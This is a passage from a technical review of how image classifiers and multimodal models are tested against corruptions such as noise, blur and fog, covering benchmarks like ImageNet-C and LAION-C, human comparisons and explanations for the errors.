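At severity 3, the measured values were 26.7 dB for JPEG compression, 15.8 dB for Gaussian noise and 12.9 dB for brightness. The typical change to a pixel is therefore almost five times as large for brightness as for JPEG compression at the same nominal level. For some corruptions, a higher severity level doesn't always mean a larger change by this measure. Elastic distortion gives 12.8 dB at severity 2 and 18.7 dB at severity 3, so the severity 3 image is closer to the original.

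PSNR doesn't measure how hard an image is to classify. Brightness changes altered the pixels more than Gaussian noise did, but caused AlexNet far fewer errors (56.5% against 88.6%). Becker and colleagues use their measurements to describe each level, and warn against using them to predict errors.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, used such measurements to design new corruptions. They took four types from the ImageNet-C files and added six that imitate faults such as dead pixels, dust and lost scan lines. They set the severities before running any classifier, which keeps the test from being fitted to one model's weaknesses. To do this, they compared 500 clean images from each dataset with their corrupted copies and required the similarity to fall at every level, from about 25 dB at severity 1 to about 12 to 14 dB at severity 5.

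Zhang and colleagues then tested three classifiers that build on CLIP, a web-scale model, and score an image on a list of named concepts before choosing a class. At severity 5 on ImageNet, Gaussian noise gave a PSNR of 13.4 dB and cut accuracy to between 5% and 9%. Covering a single patch changed the pixels more, with a PSNR of 11.8 dB, but left accuracy between 47% and 54%. They conclude that severity levels can be compared within one type of corruption but not between types. Even careful calibration can't remove this problem, because a classifier may depend heavily on something that barely affects the similarity measure.

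The second measure in both papers, structural similarity (SSIM), is harder to use. For severity-5 Gaussian noise, the figures of Becker and colleagues imply an SSIM of 0.93, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.17. The photographs differ, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. It seems more likely that the two groups computed SSIM differently. Using one paper's SSIM threshold in another could therefore produce a very different test.

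Becker and colleagues also classify corruptions by where they arise: in the environment, in the lens and sensor, in the camera's processing and compression, or in later transmission. They record the visible effect separately. A lens out of focus, a moving camera and noise-removal software can all blur an image, but defocus lasts until someone refocuses the lens, while motion blur depends on the shutter speed. A tester of the factory camera discussed earlier could ask what can go wrong at each of the four sources. This could identify problems that the ImageNet-C list omits, such as a faulty cable, and avoid tests that are irrelevant in a factory, such as snow.

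In their own experiments, camera and system failures often made the performance of object detectors drop abruptly, and the usual synthetic corruptions did not reproduce these drops well. Object detectors locate things in a scene, so the size of the losses may not carry over to classifiers.

### What an average hides

Mean corruption error can improve while accuracy on one corruption falls sharply. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained normally, one trained with Gaussian noise, and one trained on adversarially attacked images. The table gives each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

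| Network | All corruptions | Contrast, all severities | Contrast, highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 92.2% | 85.7% |
| Trained with noise (σ up to 0.1) | 81.2% | 58.9% | 19.4% |
| Trained on attacked images | 80.9% | 77.0% | 55.3% |

The noise-trained network had the best average of the three. But at the highest severity of contrast reduction, it misclassified four out of five images, while the ordinary network classified most of them correctly. Fog, which also lowers contrast, reduced its accuracy almost as badly, to 38.0% at the highest severity, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary network.

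A network's robustness to adversarial attacks does not reliably predict its robustness to a particular corruption. The network trained on attacked images resisted small attacks better than the network with no defence and performed better on corruptions on average, but it did much worse on contrast and fog.

*From Code to Field* (de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) found a similar collapse when it tested five networks on photographs of mango leaves altered by 19 corruptions. The networks had to distinguish seven diseases or types of damage from healthy leaves. A small network designed for the task had the lowest mCE. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.99 on the corruption it handled best but 0.23 on contrast. A grower who chose the network by its mCE alone would not know that it performs poorly on faded photographs.

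### What a results table should report

A results table should start with the clean error and the error for each corruption, with mCE beside them as a summary. Errors at each severity can go in an appendix, but they should be reported, because an average over five levels can hide a very poor result at one of them. The report should also state whether the model was trained on any of the tested corruptions or on similar ones, or say "unknown" if that can't be determined, as may be the case for a model trained on web-scale data.

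The table should name the reference model used to calculate any mCE. De Andrade and colleagues divided each network's errors by those of ResNet-101, the least accurate of their five networks on clean leaf images, and averaged over 19 corruptions instead of ImageNet-C's 15. Their mCE values can rank those five networks but are not comparable with ImageNet-C scores.

If the table reports an improvement, it should include the original model, tested with the same code on the same files. For example, a method called Patch Uniform lowered the mCE of its developers' ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 74.3, a gain of 6.3 points. The ImageNet-C leaderboard reproduced by Ecosyste.ms lists Patch Uniform at 74.3 and an ordinary ResNet-50 at 76.7, which makes the gain look like only 2.4 points.

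The precision of a measured error rate also depends on the number of test images. With ImageNet's 50,000 images, the standard error of an error rate near 50% is about 0.2 percentage points. With 400 photographs from a factory, it is 2.5 points, so a difference of two or three points between models could easily be chance.

Testers should also keep the classifier's output for each image, since error rates alone don't show how many images it classified correctly before a corruption and incorrectly after it. They can later use these outputs to check whether the photographs it misclassifies under noise are also the easiest to attack.

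## Checking that the corruptions are new to the model

A classifier may do well on blurred photographs because it handles damaged images in general, or only because its training data contained blurred photographs. The error rate on blurred images is the same either way. The difference matters when the model is used on images with an untested corruption, because training on blur may not help with other corruptions. Researchers call an image out-of-distribution if the model's training data contained no images of that kind.

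In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed that training on one distortion can fail to help with a similar one. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, using a different distortion for each network. Each network was far more accurate than human observers on the distortion used in its training. But the network trained on impulse noise was close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, although the two look much alike to people. Networks trained on eight distortions at once reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on a type of noise left out of training, compared with 6.25% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

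### Training images that resemble the test

Developers who report ImageNet-C scores usually keep its exact corruptions out of their data augmentation, the altered copies of images added to the training set. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that this isn't enough to ensure the corruptions are new to the model. For example, some augmentation methods overlay shifted copies of a photograph, which produces something like motion blur. Networks trained this way did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, though none had trained on motion blur itself.

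To measure the resemblance, they ran clean and altered images through a network and recorded its features, the numbers in its last hidden layer. Let f(t) be the average change in these features when alteration t is applied. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

distance = min ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

where a ranges over 100,000 sampled augmentations and the average is over random versions c of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors when their training images had come closer to the corruption.

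The formula uses the nearest augmentation rather than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. If the same holds for much larger models, a web-scale dataset wouldn't need many blurred pictures to teach a model to handle blur.

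They then made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities of this new set, called ImageNet-C-bar, so that an ordinary network would have about the same error on both sets. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. With Patch Gaussian, an augmentation that adds noise to square patches of the training images, the error was 49.3% on ImageNet-C but 56.6% on ImageNet-C-bar, so its advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 percentage points to 1.1.

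AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, kept more of its advantage, which fell from 8.9 points to 5.3. Five models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, which suggests that the new set isn't simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also object to tuning a method on ImageNet-C's four spare corruptions, because these are too similar to the 15 in the main test.

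### LAION-C

Nobody can list every kind of damage in hundreds of millions of web images, even if the developer can list the augmentations used in training. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six highly artificial distortions for testing web-scale models. The benchmark is named after LAION, a family of public collections of captioned web images used to train many such models.

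For each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, they drew 500 ImageNet photographs at random and removed by hand those that could fit two classes. They kept 273 photographs per class, or 4,368 in all. Applying each of six distortions at five levels gives 131,040 test images. The table describes the distortions and gives the accuracy of one large model, averaged over the five levels, before and after extra training on the distortions.

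| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with another picture of similar average colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness in alternating squares of a 14 × 14 grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |
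| Geometric shapes | Scatters 150 to 1,000 shapes over the image | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Li and colleagues give three arguments that these distortions are newer to web-scale models than those of ImageNet-C. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related ideas, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. This is good evidence that the old corruptions are familiar to the models, but it doesn't establish that the new ones are absent from the training data. Photomosaics and glitch art are both common on the web.

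Their second argument is that LAION-C is harder for models. The better models score close to the maximum on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C still vary widely. This is weak evidence that the corruptions are new to the models, because a familiar corruption can also be hard if it is severe. Some of the difficulty is also deliberate, since Li and colleagues set the highest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard model could do no better than guess.

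The third argument compares features computed by a version of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) between two collections of images is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ is the average of a collection's features, Σ describes how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Identical averages and variation give zero. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is the most direct of the three comparisons, but it measures the combined effect of strength and novelty, since heavier damage can also move an image's features further from those of ordinary pictures.

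The extra training in the table was a control to check whether models scored low only because the distortions had destroyed the information needed to name the object. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, on more than 336,000 distorted photographs from ImageNet's training set, separate from the test photographs. The network had already trained on two billion LAION images. Accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, and on the luminance checkerboard from 88.2% to 97.8%. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

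The control shows that many of the images the model had misclassified still contained usable information about the class, though not necessarily in the object itself. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest, and a model could learn to use the background that remains visible. The fine-tuned model's score doesn't measure its robustness to new corruptions, because the model has now been trained on these.

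### People against models

Human observers provide a reference that doesn't depend on any one network. In early comparisons, they clearly outperformed networks on distorted images. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to identify ten dog breeds in blurred and noisy photographs. People and networks did about equally well on clean images, but people did much better on distorted ones, even after the networks had been fine-tuned on blur or noise.

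The 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three networks trained on ordinary images, using twelve kinds of image change. People did better on ten of them, narrowly for low contrast and by more for blur and uniform noise. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on distorted images surpassed people, unlike Dodge and Karam's. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since Dodge and Karam fine-tuned on only 250 photographs and their distorted copies, while Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet.

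*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, and the best models were more accurate than people on most of them. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass. The biggest improvement came from larger training sets, of 14 million to 940 million images. The results left open whether the models had become more robust in general or had seen more distorted pictures during training.

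Adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack, had the opposite effect in the same study. Among five ResNet-50 networks, those with stronger adversarial training were more easily fooled by random degradations, and rotating the image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. But Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gained accuracy on average across corruptions. So adversarial training can help or harm a model's corruption score, depending on the model and the corruptions.

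LAION-C repeated the human comparison with less familiar distortions. Nineteen people classified 600 images each. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two more to choose a class, and they practised on distortions that were not in the test. Li and colleagues evaluated 58 vision models and listed detailed scores for 16 of them, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that answer questions about images.

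| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best models did about as well as the best people on the first three distortions and far better on the other three. EVA, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall score, 67.5%. The best human scores for the six distortions average 55.2%, compared with overall scores of 54.1% for GPT-4o and 50.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 19.9%, although its accuracy on clean ImageNet images was within nine percentage points of EVA's.

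These distortions may not be equally new to every model. EVA was trained partly to fill in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may have helped it with shapes and stickers. But BEiT v2, which also trained on hidden patches, reached 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on shapes, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether they make the same mistakes

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that two observers fail on the same images. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on whether they were right or wrong on at least 90% of images, even if they never make the same mistake. Error consistency corrects for this. If p is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies, then

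κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is e = 0.68. If 10 of their 20 errors fall on the same images, both are wrong on 10 and right on 70, so the observed agreement is p = 0.80 and κ = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. With 4 shared errors κ would be 0, and with all 20 shared it would be 1. Two errors on the same image count as shared even if the person answered "cat" and the model "boat".

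On LAION-C, the consistency between models and people was at most about 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by methods unlike those of human vision. But each person saw different images, so the experiment couldn't measure how consistent people are with one another.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, using earlier data from Geirhos and colleagues in which several people had seen the same images. They grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy and left out those that reduced people to guessing. People's errors matched other people's more closely than any model's did. Among the models, CLIP and BLIP, which learned from images paired with text, made the most consistently human-like errors. Convolutional networks such as ResNet made more human-like errors than vision transformers under mild distortion,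 but less human-like ones under severe distortion.

A tester can use the same formula to compare one classifier's errors under noise with its errors under attack. A high κ would mean that the images it gets wrong under noise are often the ones it gets wrong under attack.

### Noise and blur in multimodal models

Multimodal models take an image and a written question and reply in text. Several 2026 tests found that they tolerate moderate noise well. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to computer-drawn scenes and asked ten commercial models about shapes, space and physics. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 40, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 6.1, the largest loss of the ten. The 40 is presumably on the 8-bit scale, which would put it between severities 2 and 3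 of ImageNet-C. Some of the weaker models had little accuracy to lose, because they did only slightly better than always giving the same answer. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) also reports no clear loss for GLM-5.3 under noise of up to 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Stronger noise can still do great damage, as it did to the CLIP-based classifiers of Zhang and colleagues.

Blur tends to lower scores more than noise does. In *CLEAR* (2026), the multimodal model Bagel scored 56.4% under severe motion blur, 59.8% under Gaussian noise and 61.2% under JPEG compression, averaged over six sets of questions. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports 55.3% under the strongest of three levels of Gaussian blur and 58.3% under the strongest noise. These gaps depend partly on how strong each corruption was. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 84 CLIP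 models in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

The widest survey, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), tested 11 open multimodal models on 49 kinds of image change. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, even mild frosted-glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, while a severe brightness change lowered them by 1.6. Resizing and elastic distortion caused the largest losses, of up to 34 points, and severe zoom blur was also among the most harmful changes. Severe shot noise harmed some models more than others, lowering scores by 12.9 points for Google's Gemma and 5.1 for Alibaba's Qwen models.

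Models can answer some of these questions without seeing the image, so a small drop in accuracy may hide a large drop in visual ability. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the accuracy a model gains from having the image. On MMBench, the image adds 46.7 points on average, and the most severe resizing removed about 66% of this gain. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set that depends more on reasoning, the image adds only 11.9 points, so a stable score there is weaker evidence that the model's visual ability is intact.

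Flipping the pictures top to bottom lowered the MMBench score by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered it by 10.1. Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct for the altered picture, since a flip can change which object is above another and inversion changes the objects' colours.

### Choosing a benchmark by training data

If a tester only needs to know how a classifier will handle the blur from a particular camera, the test should use that blur, whether or not the model has seen it before. The training data matters when the score has to predict performance on corruptions that nobody has listed. The choice then depends on what the model has seen:

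- For a model trained only on a known set of mostly clean photographs, such as ImageNet, without strong augmentation, use ImageNet-C.
- For a model trained with strong augmentation, use ImageNet-C together with ImageNet-C-bar or other corruptions unlike the augmentations, and report the scores separately. A gain that appears only on ImageNet-C probably comes from its resemblance to the training images.
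- For a web-scale model, or one whose training data is secret, use LAION-C or newly made distortions. ImageNet-C is still useful as a measure of performance on corruptions the model has probably seen.

A new distortion should be tested by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on it, as Li and colleagues did, to check that the images can still be classified. The reported score should come from the original model. They ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but its images are public and could end up in a later web-scale dataset. For models trained after its release in 2025, a private set of distortions is safer.

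## Finding out why a corruption causes errors

Error rates show which corruptions a classifier handles badly but not why, and different causes need different fixes. Researchers have proposed several causes, and a tester can check each one by removing it, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the errors go away. A correlation between the proposed cause and the errors is weaker evidence, because heavier corruption changes many things inside a network at once.

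| Proposed cause | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network depends on detail at a scale that the corruption damages | Add stripes of one width at a time; filter out fine or coarse detail | Errors do not depend on the scale |
| Faint patterns fall below thresholds inside the network | Restore the contrast and classify again | The errors remain |
| Averages stored during training do not fit corrupted images | Recompute them from corrupted images without changing the weights | The error rate stays the same |
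| The network depends on texture | Weaken the texture but keep the outlines | Accuracy barely falls |
| The training images included nothing similar | Fine-tune on the corruption | Accuracy does not recover |

### Fine and coarse detail

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how often it repeats across an image. Stripes one pixel wide have the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold, while a gradual change from dark on the left to bright on the right has a very low frequency. The Fourier transform splits any image into a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions, each varying smoothly between dark and bright.

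Blur removes the finest stripes first. Suppose the stripes on a distant zebra are one pixel wide, with values alternating between 100 and 200. The blur kernel used earlier, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, turns each 200 into ¼ × 100 + ½ × 200 + ¼ × 100 = 150, and each 100 into ¼ × 200 + ½ × 100 + ¼ × 200 = 150. The stripes become plain grey, so a classifier can no longer use them to recognise the zebra. If the stripes are four pixels wide, the same blur changes the pixels at their edges to 125 and 175 but leaves the middle pixels at 100 and 200.

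Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how sensitive a network is to each frequency. They added one striped pattern at a time to the test images:

x′ = x + r · v · U(i, j).

Here U(i, j) is a pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 1, i and j set its frequency and direction, v sets its strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. Each point on a heat map shows the error rate for one pattern, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. For CIFAR-10, v was set to 4 and the errors were averaged over 1,000 test images.

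An ordinary network made many errors when images were altered at all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained with Gaussian noise and another trained on attacked images both made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues checked this with random noise filtered to a narrow band of frequencies. In the lowest band, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two.

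They also measured which frequencies each corruption changes. Photographs consist mostly of coarse detail, but Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it obscures mainly the fine detail. Blur also mainly alters fine detail, while fog and contrast reduction mainly alter coarse detail. This could explain why Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network did so badly on faded images, since it had learned to depend on coarse detail.

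To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with a filter applied to the input images. One filter kept only coarse detail, and the other removed only the coarsest detail. The table gives each network's accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over the five severities of each corruption.

| Images | No filter | Only coarse detail kept | Coarsest detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|
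| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |

Every change is in the direction the frequency explanation predicts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters controlled which detail each network could use. Keeping only coarse detail helped much less with noise than with frosted-glass blur, probably because Gaussian noise also has a coarse part that passes through the filter. The gains from removing the coarsest detail may not generalize, since a similar filter on CIFAR-10 slightly lowered accuracy on the contrast and fog corruptions.

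Another experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that frequency is not a complete explanation. They made "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became less sensitive to coarse stripes, as intended, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse detail, because the coarse detail in photographs contains much more information. Fog also lowers contrast, which added noise does not reproduce.

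Frequency doesn't neatly separate attacks from corruptions either. When Yin and colleagues attacked an ordinary network with PGD, the changes were spread across all frequencies. When the network was adversarially trained, the successful changes shifted towards low frequencies, which carry coarse detail. Removing fine detail, as JPEG compression does, is a poor defence because an attacker can search the remaining frequencies for changes that work.

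Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, found another difference between the two kinds of error. They measured whether two pixels, i and j, raise the score of the true class more together than separately:

interaction = f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S),

where S is a set of other visible pixels, f is the score, and the rest of the image is masked. If S is small, the interaction mostly reflects local patterns, and if S is large, it reflects patterns across the whole image. In a ResNet-18, misclassified foggy images had weaker local interactions than correctly classified clean images. Misclassified attacked images had unusually strong interactions when most of the image was visible. This suggests that fog breaks up useful local patterns while an attack creates misleading global ones. The evidence is only correlational,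 and the foggy sample was just 50 images at the highest severity.

### Faded images and stored averages

A convolutional network, such as ResNet, slides small filters over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it and adds a constant, the bias. In most designs, the network then replaces negative results with zero. An edge filter's weights add up to zero, so its weighted sum is proportional to the contrast.

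Suppose an edge filter has a response of 2.0 at full contrast and a bias of −0.5. It passes 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the next layer. At one fifth of the contrast, which is severity 3 in ImageNet-C, the response is 0.4 and the sum is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Because the sum is negative, the filter passes nothing to the next layer, even though the edge is still in the image.

This example shows how a faded edge could disappear inside a network, but not how often this happens in a real one. A tester can check whether reduced contrast causes errors this way by stretching the pixel values back to their original range before classifying the images. If most of the errors disappear, the images still contained the information needed to classify them, and the network failed because the pixel values covered a smaller range. At the highest severities, rounding in the 8-bit files may still cause some errors.

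Many convolutional networks have a related weakness in batch normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network on a steady scale. For each filter, it computes

normalised response = (z − μ) / σ,

where z is the response, μ is the average response and σ is the standard deviation. During training, the network calculates μ and σ from each batch of images. At test time, it normally uses values stored from training, which may not fit corrupted images.

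In the example, a stored μ of 0.5 and σ of 1 have the same effect as the bias of −0.5. But if every image has one fifth of the usual contrast, the true average response is 0.1 and the true standard deviation is 0.2. Using these values, the result for the faded edge is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 1.5, the same as at full contrast.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues recomputed these averages for each corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, without using labels or changing the network's weights. This lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 62.2. A concurrent paper, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), also reports a significant improvement from this method.

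The gain differed between families of corruption. In the table, "added errors" are those beyond the network's clean error of 23.9%.

| Family | Error with stored averages | Error with recomputed averages | Share of added errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3% | 58.4% | 30% |
| Blur | 64.9% | 55.7% | 22% |
| Weather | 53.9% | 43.8% | 33% |
| Digital (includes contrast) | 54.4% | 41.5% | 42% |

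Schneider and colleagues conclude that the mismatch in averages and spreads can explain most of the accuracy lost to corruption. Their results support a weaker claim, because recomputing the averages removed only about 31% of the added errors overall. The remaining errors may have other causes, or may come from changes that this correction can't undo.

Control experiments make the partial explanation more convincing. When all the corruptions and severities were shuffled together, recomputing the averages barely changed the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. This fits the explanation, because one set of averages can't suit noisy, blurred and faded images at once. Recomputing the averages would work better for images from a factory camera with a dirty lens, because they would all have much the same fault.

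Removing batch normalisation only partly solves the problem. Two kinds of ResNet-50 built without it had mean corruption errors of 72.0 and 72.4, lower than the ordinary network's but much higher than the corrected one's. Schneider and colleagues suggest that corruption also shifts the activations inside these networks, but in a way that is harder to correct.

The correction also didn't help networks with much larger training sets. It lowered the error score of a ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, from 66.6 to 56.7 when the network was trained only on ImageNet. For one first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the score went from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got slightly worse. Mismatched averages are therefore an unlikely cause of errors in a model trained on web-scale data, and many vision transformers don't store such averages.

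Schneider and colleagues also found that corruptions caused more errors when they shifted the internal averages and spreads further. This is only a correlation, because higher severity can increase both the shift and the errors. It was also too loose to predict errors precisely. When they fitted a line to one spare corruption in each family and used it to predict errors on the others, the predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for noise and 11 for blur.

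In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of each first-layer filter in a ResNet-18 by dividing the change in its output by the change the corruption made to the image. They then switched off either the more stable or the less stable half of the filters and retrained only a final classifying layer on clean images. The network that kept the stable filters lost less accuracy under corruption. This is good evidence that unstable early filters contribute to the errors, although a network can also lose less accuracy because its clean accuracy was lower.

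### Texture and shape

Texture is a repeating surface pattern, such as fur or elephant skin, while shape is the outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Noise and blur can ruin a texture while leaving the outline visible, so a network that depends on texture should classify noisy and blurred images poorly.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed the images to ten people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

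They then repainted the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. Another, trained on both the repainted and the original photographs, had a mean corruption error of 69.3, compared with 76.7 for one trained only on the originals. It improved strongly on all 15 corruptions except zoom blur and brightness.

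These results fit the texture explanation, but repainting also exposes the network to more varied images, which could improve robustness by itself. The network trained only on repainted pictures did worse than the ordinary one on blurred images, possibly because it depended on sharp edges.

The cue-conflict test may also exaggerate the preference for texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports an experiment that replaced the textured backgrounds with white, then gradually restored them. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount of background texture.

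Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make the same criticism of the backgrounds and add others. The images meant to show only texture also contained colours and pieces of shape, and people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. A more basic objection is that a network may prefer one cue when cues conflict but still be able to classify images without it.

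They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | Weaker texture | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | No colour |
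|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. However, the tests were not equally severe. By their measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. The experiment shows that ResNet-50 can still classify images with much weaker texture, but it doesn't show whether the network could do so with no texture.

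Some errors on blurred images may also come from damaged edges rather than lost texture. In their measurements, a moderate Gaussian blur left 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape information, compared with 52% and 80% for the bilateral filter. Networks relied on different features for different tasks. Those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour, so testers should repeat the experiment on their own classifier.

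### Training on the wrong corruption

A network may fail on blurred images because it has never trained on any. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) tested this by fine-tuning VGG-16 on mixtures of sharp and blurred photographs. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

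| Test images | Original network | Fine-tuned with defocus blur | Fine-tuned with camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Strong defocus blur | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Straight horizontal motion | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the blurred images still contained enough information to classify them. Training on one type of blur often improved accuracy on another, but not always. Training on defocus blur helped with camera shake but slightly reduced accuracy on straight-line motion blur. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that this is because defocus removes fine detail in every direction, while straight-line motion removes it in only one. In the most extreme case, a network fine-tuned only on strongly defocused images classified just 16.1% of sharp photographs correctly.

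Training on one kind of noise also doesn't always help with another, as Geirhos and colleagues found earlier with impulse and uniform noise. But Yin and colleagues found good transfer between the noise types in ImageNet-C. Training a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise of varying strength raised its accuracy from 42.1% to 67.9% on impulse noise and from 42.9% to 68.2% on shot noise.

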